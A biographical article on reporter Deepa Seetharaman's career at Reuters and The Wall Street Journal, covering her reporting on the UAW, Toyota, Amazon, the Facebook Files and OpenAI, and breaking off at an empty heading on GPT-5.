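# Deepa Seetharaman: her career as a reporter at Reuters and The Wall Street Journal

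## Education and first years at Reuters

Deepa Seetharaman is an American business and technology reporter. She covers artificial intelligence, particularly OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for Reuters in San Francisco. She began her career at Reuters, moved to The Wall Street Journal in March 2015 and returned to Reuters ten years later. Biographies that still place her at the Journal are out of date. The National Press Foundation lists her as a Reuters technology correspondent, and Insurance Journal, a trade publication that reprints Reuters stories, carried two of her reports on OpenAI in August 2026.

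| Dates | Employer | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2008 | Reuters, New York | US stock market |
| By September 2011 to at least January 2014 | Reuters, Detroit | Carmakers and the car workers' union |
| 2014 to early 2015 | Reuters, San Francisco | E-commerce, including Amazon and eBay |
| March 2015 to about 2023 | The Wall Street Journal | Facebook (later Meta), other social media, technology and politics |
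| About 2023 to spring 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | AI and OpenAI |
| Since 2025 | Reuters, San Francisco | AI and OpenAI |

Each of these subjects was a beat, meaning a company, industry or topic that a reporter covers continuously. A byline names the writer of a story, and a co-byline names two or more. Reuters is a news agency that sells its reports to other outlets to reprint, so her early work appears on Fox Business, on a Spanish financial site and in the insurance press. Enterprise reporting means longer stories that a reporter develops independently of the day's announcements.

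### Medill and the stock market

Seetharaman graduated from Northwestern University's Medill school of journalism. Its alumni magazine, Medill Magazine, lists her as "BSJ08", meaning she received a Bachelor of Science in Journalism in 2008. The entry, *Emily Glazer (BSJ10) and Deepa Seetharaman (BSJ08)*, is about a prize for the Facebook Files, The Wall Street Journal's 2021 series based on internal Facebook documents.

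Seetharaman graduated in 2008, during the financial crisis, and was writing about it by the end of the year. She has the sole byline on the Reuters stock market report from New York for December 24, 2008, according to an archived page of the AFX financial news feed. Shares rose that day in a session shortened for the holiday. She attributed the rise to economic data that were weak but less bad than investors had feared, and to cheaper oil and bargain hunting, which helped airline and retail stocks. Such reports are routine agency work, and reporters have to explain the day's prices within minutes of the close.

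Her biographies don't say when she moved to Detroit. The earliest firm evidence that she was there is *Carpocalypse, Now At The UAW* (2011), a September post on the car industry website The Truth About Cars. It praised a long report by Seetharaman and "her boss", Kevin Krolicki, who ran the Reuters bureau in Detroit. She had probably arrived some time before, since the report drew on a decade of financial filings and dozens of interviews.

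### The finances of the United Auto Workers

That report was about the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents factory workers at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. General Motors and Chrysler had gone through bankruptcy and a government rescue two years earlier. Seetharaman and Krolicki argued in *Crunch time at America's richest union* that Detroit's next financial crisis might hit the union instead of a carmaker.

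Their case started with the union's income. Members paid monthly dues equal to two hours' wages, so its income depended on membership and wages. Membership had dropped from a peak of 1.5 million in 1979 to under 377,000 in 2010. Pay for new hires had dropped too. Under a two-tier deal negotiated in 2007, they started at about $30,000 a year, whereas some workers in the late 1990s had made more than $100,000 with overtime. The union did not cut its spending to match, and it covered the difference by selling investments and a handful of properties. Those sales rose from $7.3 million between 2000 and 2006 to nearly $222 million between 2007 and 2009.

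The UAW still had more than $1 billion in assets, almost twice as much as the next richest union, but $763 million of that was in its strike fund. In 2006 delegates voted to take about $110 million from the fund to recruit new members, and in 2010 they approved up to $160 million more over four years. Bob King, the UAW's president, wanted to win over workers at the foreign-owned car plants of the American South, where the union had failed repeatedly. "We're taking a big risk on money from our strike fund," he told Reuters.

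Seetharaman and Krolicki reported two very different estimates of how long the UAW's money would last. Before that summer's contract talks, the labor-relations department of one Detroit carmaker had asked the company's economist, who forecast three to five years if nothing changed. Reuters learned this from an unnamed person who had seen the forecast, but could not check its assumptions. The reporters made their own estimate from the union's cash and investments outside the strike fund, which had lost $44 million in value in 2009. At that rate, the UAW would use up all its cash and liquid investments in just over 20 years. They wrote that even this might be too pessimistic, because it left out investment gains, further cost cuts and dues from any new members, and was based on a terrible year. Kristin Dziczek, an analyst at the Center for Automotive Research who had worked for both the UAW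 and General Motors, called the years from 2007 to 2010 an "anomaly", and union officials agreed.

The union did not dispute the basic problem. Its secretary-treasurer, Dennis Williams, said of the asset sales that "we don't want to continue that strategy." But the union defended some of the smaller sums the reporters had found in the filings, including $5,000 for flyswatters with the UAW logo, $33,000 for bowling bags and ball buffers, and $346,000 for golf outings and spending at golf resorts. It said that in some areas only the resorts had rooms big enough for its meetings. The UAW had also spent more than $300,000 on a failed campaign to make Toyota keep a California plant open. Almost $65,000 of that went to a firm developing a website critical of Toyota's safety policies. The UAW scrapped the site before it went live.

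The next annual filing gave some support to the "anomaly" reading. Seetharaman (2012), in *UAW membership up in 2011, but money woes linger*, reported that the union had gained 4,107 members, about 1 percent, and that dues income had risen for the first time since 2003. Sales of investments and other assets supplied 16 percent of the union's cash receipts in 2011, down from 23 percent the year before but still well above the pre-2007 share of 1 percent or less.

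### The 2012 Loeb nomination

This work brought Seetharaman her first major award nomination, for a Gerald Loeb Award, an annual American prize for business journalism. UCLA Anderson School of Management (2012), which runs the awards, named her a joint finalist in beat reporting with four Reuters colleagues, Krolicki, Bernie Woodall, Ben Klayman and Jan Schwartz, for "United Auto Workers Union Coverage".

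The school's announcement gives the title of the coverage but doesn't list the stories. Two long reports from 2011 fit it closely. The first is Seetharaman and Krolicki's September report on the union's finances, to which Woodall and Klayman contributed reporting. The second, *The UAW's last stand* (Woodall, Klayman and Schwartz, 2011), came out at the end of December and described King's plan to organise the American plants of Volkswagen and Daimler with help from the German union IG Metall. Seetharaman and Krolicki contributed reporting to it. Together, the two bylines contain exactly the five names on the Loeb list.

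They did not win. John Fauber of the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel won the beat reporting award for a series called "Side Effects", according to the Associated Press list of winners from the June 2012 ceremony. Three Detroit Free Press reporters won the breaking news award for covering the contract talks between General Motors and the UAW, which had just ended when Seetharaman and Krolicki published. Talking Biz News, which follows business journalists' careers, later wrote that Seetharaman had been a finalist for reporting on the union's "financial woes". That fairly describes her main part in the work, but the nomination was for all five and covered their reporting on the union as a whole.

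### Safety stories and a failed carmaker

Much of Seetharaman's other reporting in Detroit responded to outside events, such as lawsuits and test results. On December 26, 2012, she and Woodall reported that Toyota had agreed to spend $1.1 billion to settle US class actions claiming that its vehicles accelerated unintentionally. The settlement covered about 16 million vehicles from model years 1998 to 2010. According to the text in Insurance Journal (2012), it included $250 million for former owners who had sold their cars at reduced prices and another $250 million for owners whose cars could not take a new brake override system. Toyota would install that system in more than 2.7 million vehicles. The plaintiffs' lawyers stood to receive up to $200 million in fees and $27 million in costs.

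The deal covered economic losses but not claims over deaths and injuries. Toyota admitted no fault. Its American general counsel, Christopher Reynolds, said that "reliable scientific evidence" had confirmed the safety of its electronic throttle controls, and the company blamed ill-fitting floor mats and sticky gas pedals. Woodall and Seetharaman noted that a study by the federal road safety regulator and NASA had also found no link between the electronics and the reported incidents.

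A month later she shared a byline with Tim Hepher on a story from outside the car industry. The Boeing 787 Dreamliner fleet was grounded, and authorities were investigating a battery fire on one of the planes and smoke on another. In a report datelined Paris and Detroit, Hepher and Seetharaman revealed that Boeing's rival Airbus had warned airlines about lithium batteries at a customer forum in March 2012, ten months earlier. The reporters had seen the slides from the forum, where Airbus described the danger of thermal runaway, uncontrolled overheating that can end in flames, smoke or an explosion.

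The warning was general rather than aimed at Boeing. According to the full text in Insurance Journal (2013), the slides covered consumer gadgets carried in the cabin or in baggage, the batteries in emergency flashlights and beacons, and batteries built into aircraft. The slide on built-in batteries showed Airbus's own planned A350, in which the company intended to use lithium-ion batteries. Airbus declined to comment on the presentation, maintained that its design was safe, and said it would study any recommendations from the 787 investigation. On February 15, without waiting for those recommendations, it announced that the A350 would enter service with older nickel-cadmium batteries (Centre for Aviation, *Airbus activates “Plan B” for the A350 XWB batteries*, 2013). It explained that the causes of the two incidents remained unknown, and nothing in the announcement connects the decision to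 the Reuters story.

The last dated car story under her name, from January 22, 2014, is a short solo piece about crash tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, had run 11 very small cars into a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, with only part of the front end hitting it. Most cars have a safety cage that can withstand a head-on collision. In this test, the force goes to the less protected outer edge, and much of it reaches the front wheel and suspension, which can badly injure the driver's legs and feet. The Chevrolet Spark was rated "acceptable" overall, four cars were "marginal" and six were "poor", with the Honda Fit and Fiat 500 the worst. Seetharaman's story, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2014), explains that minicars help carmakers meet fuel economy rules but can weigh over 1,500 pounds less than the average vehicle, which is a disadvantage in a crash.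 The story relies on the institute's account and includes no reply from any carmaker.

A better example of her enterprise reporting from these years is a June 2013 investigation of Fisker Automotive, a California startup that had stopped building its plug-in hybrid sports sedan, the Karma. She wrote it with Paul Lienert, and Reuters ran it as a special report titled *Bad Karma*. According to Digital Trends, they calculated from company records that Fisker had lost at least $35,000 on each of the 2,450 Karmas it built. The trouble began around June 2011, when the US Department of Energy cut off a $529 million line of credit after Fisker had drawn about $192 million. Private investors put $525 million into the company. According to Jalopnik's *How Fisker Blew $1.4 Billion And Lost $35,000 On Each Car*, nobody told them about the cut-off, and they heard optimistic sales forecasts instead. As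 in the UAW report, the reporters used an organisation's own records to show that its finances were much worse than its public image suggested.

### Amazon and eBay from San Francisco

Within months of the crash test story, she had moved to another city and switched to covering technology. In a February 2025 interview, PEN America's *Is fear around AI overblown*, she said she had been covering technology for about 11 years, which puts the start in early 2014. She listed Amazon first ("I covered Amazon for a minute"), then Facebook, then AI. Her Amazon beat also included eBay, according to her older biographies.

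One story from the new beat, published by Reuters on June 10, 2014, reported that Amazon was planning a marketplace for local services, where customers could find anyone from a babysitter to a handyman. VINnews' *Amazon.com Plans Local Services Marketplace This Year* (2014), one of many reprints, attributes the plan to "several people familiar with the matter" and notes that Amazon declined to comment. The company had approached tradespeople directly, along with startups in Seattle and San Francisco that already matched them with customers.

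The sources said Amazon would open the services marketplace in a single market to gauge demand and test the logistics before expanding across the country. BusinessTech's *Amazon targets services marketplace* (2014) compared this with the company's grocery service, Amazon Fresh, which spent years in Seattle before it reached San Francisco and Los Angeles. ITPro's *Amazon to launch services marketplace in 2014* (2014) picked up Amazon's plan to back the quality of the work with the guarantee it already gave on goods from outside sellers. The marketplace threatened review sites such as Yelp and Angie's List, and the home improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, which had invested in similar referral services.

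The UAW had to file its accounts with the Labor Department, and Toyota's settlement was in a court docket, so anyone could check Seetharaman's Detroit stories about them against a document. Amazon did not have to disclose a product it had not launched, so readers had to trust Reuters's judgment of its unnamed sources. Seetharaman covered e-commerce for about a year before the Journal hired her to cover Facebook, another company whose plans reporters often had to learn from insiders.

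## Covering Facebook for The Wall Street Journal

Seetharaman joined the Journal's global technology bureau in March 2015 and covered Facebook, LinkedIn and other technology companies. In a staff memo of December 6, 2018, reproduced in *WSJ shuffles media reporters, has openings* (Roush, 2018), the business editor Jamie Heller called her "our Facebook reporter". Heller wrote that in 2019 she would give up the daily Facebook beat for "a more thematic beat around social media", which Talking Biz News described as enterprise reporting.

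Heller singled out a 2017 feature on Facebook's live-video efforts and a November 2018 scoop about turmoil among its leaders. The memo also praised her exclusive reporting with Kirsten Grind on the company's internal thinking.

### Onavo and Facebook's rivals

In August 2017 Seetharaman and Betsy Morris reported that Facebook was using a phone app called Onavo Protect to watch its competitors. Facebook had bought the app's Israeli maker, Onavo, in 2013. Facebook offered the app free, promising to "keep you and your data safe" with a virtual private network, which encrypts internet traffic and routes it through another company's servers, in this case Facebook's. Whenever someone opened an app or website, Onavo logged it in a database. Facebook's product teams could then look up which apps people used, how often and for how long. If an app left its data unencrypted, they could also see how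 many photos its average user posted in a week.

Fox Business' *Facebook's Onavo Gives Social-Media Firm Inside Peek at Rivals' Users* carries the news agency text of the story, whose reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Facebook's use of the data. Those people said Onavo had shown that WhatsApp was on 99 percent of Android phones in Spain, which helped persuade Facebook to buy the messaging service for what became $22 billion. In late 2016 Facebook employees could see that Snapchat's growth was slowing, months before its parent company told investors. Daring Fireball's *Inside Facebook’s Institutional Policy of Copying Competitors* (2017) quotes a companion story by the same two reporters, which described an "early-bird tool" that used Onavo data to alert Facebook to promising services.

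Facebook did not deny any of this. A spokesman said it was clear to people who downloaded Onavo what information it collected, and that "websites and apps have used market-research services for years." The privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "affiliates". But Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the reporters that Facebook was turning consumers' data into "competitive intelligence" that could be used against their interests. A lawyer who advises app publishers thought the practice might break Apple's rules for developers. Apple and Facebook declined to comment on that.

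### Shelved research on divisiveness

The enterprise beat gave Seetharaman time for longer investigations, several of them with Jeff Horwitz, who later shared a byline with her at Reuters. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), published on May 26, 2020, reported that Facebook had studied whether its platform was dividing people, concluded that in some cases it was, and then largely shelved the research. The article relied on internal documents and on people familiar with the work. Employees had told senior executives in a 2018 presentation that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

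In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site and that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." Most of those joins came through two features that suggested groups to users. The percentage doesn't show how many people joined or whether membership changed their views, but it makes it hard for Facebook to argue that extremists had simply found each other.

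Two sets of employees worked on the problem in 2017 and 2018. A task force called Common Ground looked for ways to make arguments less hostile, such as moving a fight about vaccines from a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. Newly created Integrity Teams, whose job was to reduce fake news, spam and clickbait, noticed that a small pool of very active, very partisan users accounted for much of the bad behavior.

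Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led Facebook's Integrity Team for the news feed, wanted to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored, through a proposal called "Sparing Sharing". Facebook's ranking system rewarded engagement, so a person who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over what others saw than a person who interacted with 15. Some of the hyperactive accounts were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Under the proposal, content popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach.

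Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected. According to people who heard the discussion, he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared enthusiastically to sell cookies. In a short meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the change but cut its weighting by 80 percent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the staff not to bring him anything like it again. Uribe left within the year and told the Journal on the record that frustration with the executives was the reason.

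The dispute was partly political. Facebook's researchers had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even a neutral measure against clickbait affected conservatives more. Uribe said the opposite was true in other countries. Kaplan told the reporters he didn't remember the Girl Scout example but recalled worrying about publishers with enthusiastic followings. He said he had tried to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process".

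Facebook responded formally a day later in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, a post by Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity. Rosen (2020) accused the Journal of having "wilfully ignored critical facts" and of building its case on "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against". He wrote that Facebook had instead given friends and family priority over news in the feed, stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules, and built a safety and security workforce of more than 35,000 people.

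Rosen did not dispute any document or figure in the story, and the charge that it ignored Facebook's efforts was too strong. Horwitz and Seetharaman had reported several "partial victories", including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. But some of the article's framing went further than its evidence. Near the top, the reporters wrote that Facebook's experts believed the company could mitigate many of the problems and that "the company chose not to", although Sparing Sharing had gone ahead in a weaker form. The Journal's podcast about the story, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), went further still by saying that executives took no steps against polarization, and it now carries a correction.

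### Instagram and teenage girls

Horwitz then obtained far more documents than those behind the 2020 story from a whistleblower, the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen. These documents became the basis of the Facebook Files, which the Journal began publishing in September 2021. Seetharaman shared the byline on one of the first stories, about Facebook's research into how Instagram, its photo-sharing app, affected teenagers.

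*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described five internal presentations made over 18 months. Facebook's researchers had run focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with data on what those people saw on Instagram and how long they spent there. The researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." They thought some of the harm was specific to Instagram, because it focuses on bodies and lifestyles, while TikTok is about performance and Snapchat's joke filters keep attention on the face.

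The reporters contrasted these findings with the company's public statements. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said its effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, Facebook sent a six-page letter that did not include the research and said the company kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion. "For me, this isn't dirty laundry," Mosseri said in an interview for the story. "I'm actually very proud of this research."

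Teenagers in focus groups had said that "like" counts made them anxious, so Facebook tested hiding the counts in an effort called Project Daisy. Hiding them did not measurably improve well-being. Facebook still offered the option to all users in May 2021, after senior executives argued to Zuckerberg that parents and the press would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Mosseri publicly acknowledged at the time that the change made little difference to how people felt.

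Facebook objected mainly to how the Journal had read the surveys. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that "one in three" referred to girls who had told researchers they had body image problems, not to all teenage girls. Of that group, 22 percent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues on the slide, Raychoudhury added, struggling girls said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt lonely in the past month, for example, 51 percent said it made things better and 13 percent said it made things worse.

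The same problem affected the story's most alarming figures. The Journal reported that, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American teenagers traced them to Instagram. Facebook surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, and about 1 percent of them said they had suicidal thoughts that began on the app. These figures can both be right because the Journal's percentages are shares of the teenagers with suicidal thoughts, while the 1 percent is a share of everyone surveyed. Another slide, on which teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups of only 40 people, chosen because they already had difficulties such as low mood or poor self-esteem.

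It wasn't quite fair of Raychoudhury to write that the Journal had not made the "one in three" distinction explicit. The article attributed the figure to research on "teen girls who experience the issues", and also reported that most teenagers could manage the effects and that some of the samples were small. But a reader could easily miss those qualifications under a headline that called Instagram toxic for teen girls. The article's text also reported that 14 percent of American boys felt worse about themselves because of Instagram, but left out the 50 percent who felt better.

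Defending Facebook, Raychoudhury stressed that the research "did not measure causal relationships", but that applies equally to the 11 issues on which girls said Instagram helped. Whether they said Instagram helped or hurt, teenagers were giving their own explanation of how they felt, so the surveys could not establish that it had improved or harmed anyone's mental health. Facebook's researchers had nevertheless been warning executives about a group of vulnerable users, and the company had withheld those warnings from senators who asked.

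On September 29, three days after publishing its rebuttal, Facebook gave Congress the two main slide decks and released them publicly with its own annotations. It also paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram, which Mosseri had told the reporters was still in the works. The company announced the pause within two weeks of the article, according to the project description in the Online News Association's *The Facebook Files*. On October 5, Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) is the record of that hearing.

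### Engineers' doubts about AI and hate speech

Later that month the Journal reported on Facebook executives' years-old claim that artificial intelligence would deal with most of the harmful material on the site. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) summarised the story without naming its reporters. Roush (2025), in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*, lists "how AI systems struggle with racist and hateful content" among the subjects Seetharaman covered at the Journal, which fits this part of the series.

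The software was a set of classifiers, programs trained on examples to estimate whether a post breaks a rule. They had trouble with videos filmed by gunmen and with racist rants, and one confused cockfights with car crashes, which puzzled researchers for weeks. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts removed automatically accounted for only 2 percent of the views of hate speech on Facebook, and thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure for hate speech at 3 to 5 percent, and the figure for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement at 0.6 percent. Meanwhile Facebook had cut the time its human reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and relied more on the software.

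Facebook's public figures were very different. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, wrote that of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems had found over 97 percent before any user reported it, and that hate speech made up 0.05 percent of what people viewed. These figures don't contradict the engineers' estimates, because each is a percentage of a different total.

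| Measure | What it divides | Figure in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive detection rate | Hate speech that Facebook's systems found first, as a share of all the hate speech it removed | Over 97% |
| Share that AI removed | Views of the hate speech posts that AI removed, as a share of all views of hate speech | 3–5% |
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech, as a share of all views of anything on Facebook | About 0.05% |

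If Facebook removes 100 hateful posts and its software found 97 of them before anyone complained, the proactive rate is 97 percent, whether the site still holds ten other hateful posts or ten million. Prevalence does count views of the posts that stay up, but as a share of all views on Facebook, most of which are of harmless content. A prevalence of 0.05 percent means 500 views of hate speech in every million. If AI removes the posts responsible for 5 percent of those 500 views, the overall rate looks tiny even though 475 of them remain.

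A tiny rate can also mean a lot of hate speech on a site as large as Facebook. In November 2020, when Facebook first published the measure, the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, calculated that users might be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion times a week. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that people should not use the measure to draw conclusions about the average user's experience. By the following autumn, the company had cut prevalence by almost half. If total viewing was unchanged, the League's method would still give up to about 5 billion views of hate speech a week.

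Facebook's strongest argument was that deletion is only one of its tools. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the engineers' percentages left out others, such as showing a suspect post to fewer people. Rosen said the company deleted posts automatically only when it was very confident, since software can easily mistake a person describing or condemning abuse for the abuser. So the 3 to 5 percent does not measure how much hate speech AI could recognise. The software had probably flagged some of the rest and pushed it down the feed, which would reduce prevalence without adding to removals.

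Even so, Rosen conceded the Journal's point about the most flattering number, writing that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing". A year earlier, in his reply to Horwitz and Seetharaman's story on divisiveness, he had cited that rate, then almost 90 percent, as evidence of progress. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* noted that the company had not answered the Journal's claim that it had turned to AI to save money. Outsiders could not check the prevalence figure, and Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, complained that Facebook would never "show their work". In November, Rosen (2021) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* that prevalence had fallen for a fourth straight quarter and said the accounting firm EY would audit the company's measurements, with results due in spring 2022.

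More than a year before ChatGPT, this reporting already covered the limits of AI by comparing executives' promises with what their own engineers wrote in private. The engineer's 2019 warning that Facebook "possibly never will have a model that captures even a majority of integrity harms" is now less convincing than the criticism of the statistics, because it concerned an older kind of software. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has since been moving moderation to large language models, which are meant to cope better with satire and changing slang. According to The Decoder, one insider says the models still take down harmless posts and that the company is introducing them with too little oversight.

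### Awards for the Facebook Files

Horwitz led the series, and several juries named only him. The Deadline Club, the New York chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists, counted ten reporters and 17 stories in a citation quoted in *We Won a Loeb Award for our Facebook Files Series* (Purnell, 2022). Two organisations honored Seetharaman by name: the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), according to its *2021 Best in Business Awards Honorees*, and the Gerald Loeb Awards, where she had been a finalist ten years earlier for covering the car workers' union. *NY Times, WSJ both take home three Loeb Awards* (Roush, 2022) and the organisers' announcement on PR Newswire (2022) list the same eight Loeb winners for the series.

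The entries credited to "Horwitz and staff" come from Roush's *STAT, WSJ among winners of Polk Awards* (2022) and *WSJ's Horwitz and staff wins NY Press Club's highest award*, and from Scripps' *The Facebook Files*. Scripps lists the series under its Ursula and Gilbert Farfel Prize for investigative reporting and praises the work, but doesn't say whether the series won.

| Award | Result | Who was named |
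|---|---|---|
| SABEW, investigative reporting (large newsrooms) | Won | Jeff Horwitz, Georgia Wells, Justin Scheck, Deepa Seetharaman, Newley Purnell |
| George Polk Award, business reporting | Won | Horwitz and the Journal's staff |
| Deadline Club, public service | Won | Horwitz and the Facebook Files team |
| New York Press Club, Gold Keyboard | Won | Horwitz and the Journal's staff |
| Gerald Loeb Award, beat reporting | Won | Horwitz, Wells, Seetharaman, Keach Hagey, Scheck, Purnell, Sam Schechner, Emily Glazer |
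| Scripps Howard Award, national or international investigative reporting | Result not stated | Horwitz and the Journal's staff |

The series was a finalist for the Online News Association's prize for innovation in investigative journalism. Horwitz was one of two winners of the Christopher J. Welles Memorial Prize, for the Facebook Files, according to Columbia Journalism School's *Announcing the Winners of the 2022 Welles and WERT Prizes* (2022). Seetharaman did not share that prize, which is open only to former fellows of the school's business journalism program.

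Before she moved to AI in about 2023, Seetharaman also covered the intersection of technology and politics for the Journal. According to Roush, she also covered antitrust and profiled Silicon Valley executives there.

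## Covering artificial intelligence and OpenAI for The Wall Street Journal

Seetharaman was covering OpenAI for the Journal by mid-2023, when she and Tom Dotan wrote *Microsoft and OpenAI Forge Awkward Partnership as Tech's New Power Couple*, about conflicts between OpenAI and its largest investor. She spent her first months on the beat asking people what AI was. "Nobody had a definition that matched anybody else," she told PEN America in a February 2025 interview.

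OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and staff, according to *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023). The nonprofit's board kept control of that arm, so a few directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no examples. Microsoft offered to hire him, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was chief executive again. Seetharaman covered the investors' campaign in *OpenAI Investors Keep Pushing for Sam Altman's Return*. At the end of the month, she reported that the new board would let Microsoft send a nonvoting observer.

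She also tried to explain why the board had acted. In *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, published on November 22, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) linked the dispute to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. McMillan and Seetharaman wrote that these supporters believed carefully developed AI could bring a golden age but failure could be catastrophic, and that the movement had divided staff and executives at AI companies. The story presented Altman's firing as a sign of the movement's influence and his return as a sign of its limits.

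Some evidence supported this. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Altman confronted her about it and approached other directors about replacing her. Another Journal story that week reported that effective altruism had affected OpenAI's politics for months, particularly after a jury convicted the movement's most famous supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

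But the directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty. When they compared notes, some felt he had given directors the false impression that others on the board supported removing Toner. A person familiar with his thinking later said he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The company released only a summary of the review, and the conclusion suited the company. Still, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a later book by Seetharaman's colleague Keach Hagey, also describes a board that had come to distrust Altman and could not persuade his staff to share that distrust.

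The effective altruism explanation was also useful to Altman's side. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who advised Altman that weekend, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup.

In December Seetharaman and Meghan Bobrowsky interviewed Toner for *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Toner defended the firing but would not say specifically what led to it.

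On December 24, Seetharaman and several colleagues published *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, about the three organisations Altman had run: Loopt, a location-sharing startup; Y Combinator, which invests in young companies; and OpenAI. They reported that he had lost the confidence of senior people at all three. At Loopt, senior employees had twice taken their complaints to the board. The story also explained why the promotion of a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, had upset Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors.

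This is a better explanation than the one in the November story, because people at Loopt were not arguing about whether AI would destroy humanity. The same history can also be read in Altman's favor, since powerful people who knew him kept backing him and he got a bigger job after each dispute.

The board's vague charge about candor also led to an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In February 2024 Seetharaman reported, under her sole byline, that the agency was examining Altman's internal communications as it investigated whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

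### Rushed products and safety tests

On September 25, 2024, Seetharaman and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. According to *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*, the nonprofit would own a stake in the new business, and so would Altman, who had not owned one before. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $6.5 billion at the time, and the new investors, unlike earlier ones, would have no cap on their profits. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned the same day.

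Two days later the Journal published *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, in which current and former employees told Seetharaman that the company had rushed product announcements and safety testing. Their main example was GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024. Executives wanted to present it before Google's annual developer conference, so the safety staff had nine days to test it. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results, which suggested that the model was safe to release. People familiar with the project said that a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs or doing something dangerous.

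In its published safety assessment of GPT-4o, from August 2024, OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of the model's text slightly above the line between low and medium risk. The company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models, so if the employees were describing the same result, the release did not break those rules. Their complaint about the process would still be valid, because OpenAI should have known the result before the launch.

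The Washington Post had reported on the same tests that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the Post's story, in which three sources described pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Post's one week and the Journal's nine days are close enough to support each other, although their reporters may have talked to some of the same people.

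The Sun Journal carried a report that included OpenAI's reply to these earlier complaints. A company representative said the team responsible for the tests had the full support of top executives. He had realised in April that the timing would be tight, and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already checked. The plan depended on the tests finding any problem in time, and the staff doubted that they could.

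On October 1, Seetharaman discussed the upheaval in *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart* (2024), a podcast episode from The Journal whose description refers to a "permanent change to OpenAI's ethos". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor who studies nonprofits, said in Fortune that the changes put profits ahead of safety. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still partly controls it, according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI*.

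### The delay and cost of GPT-5

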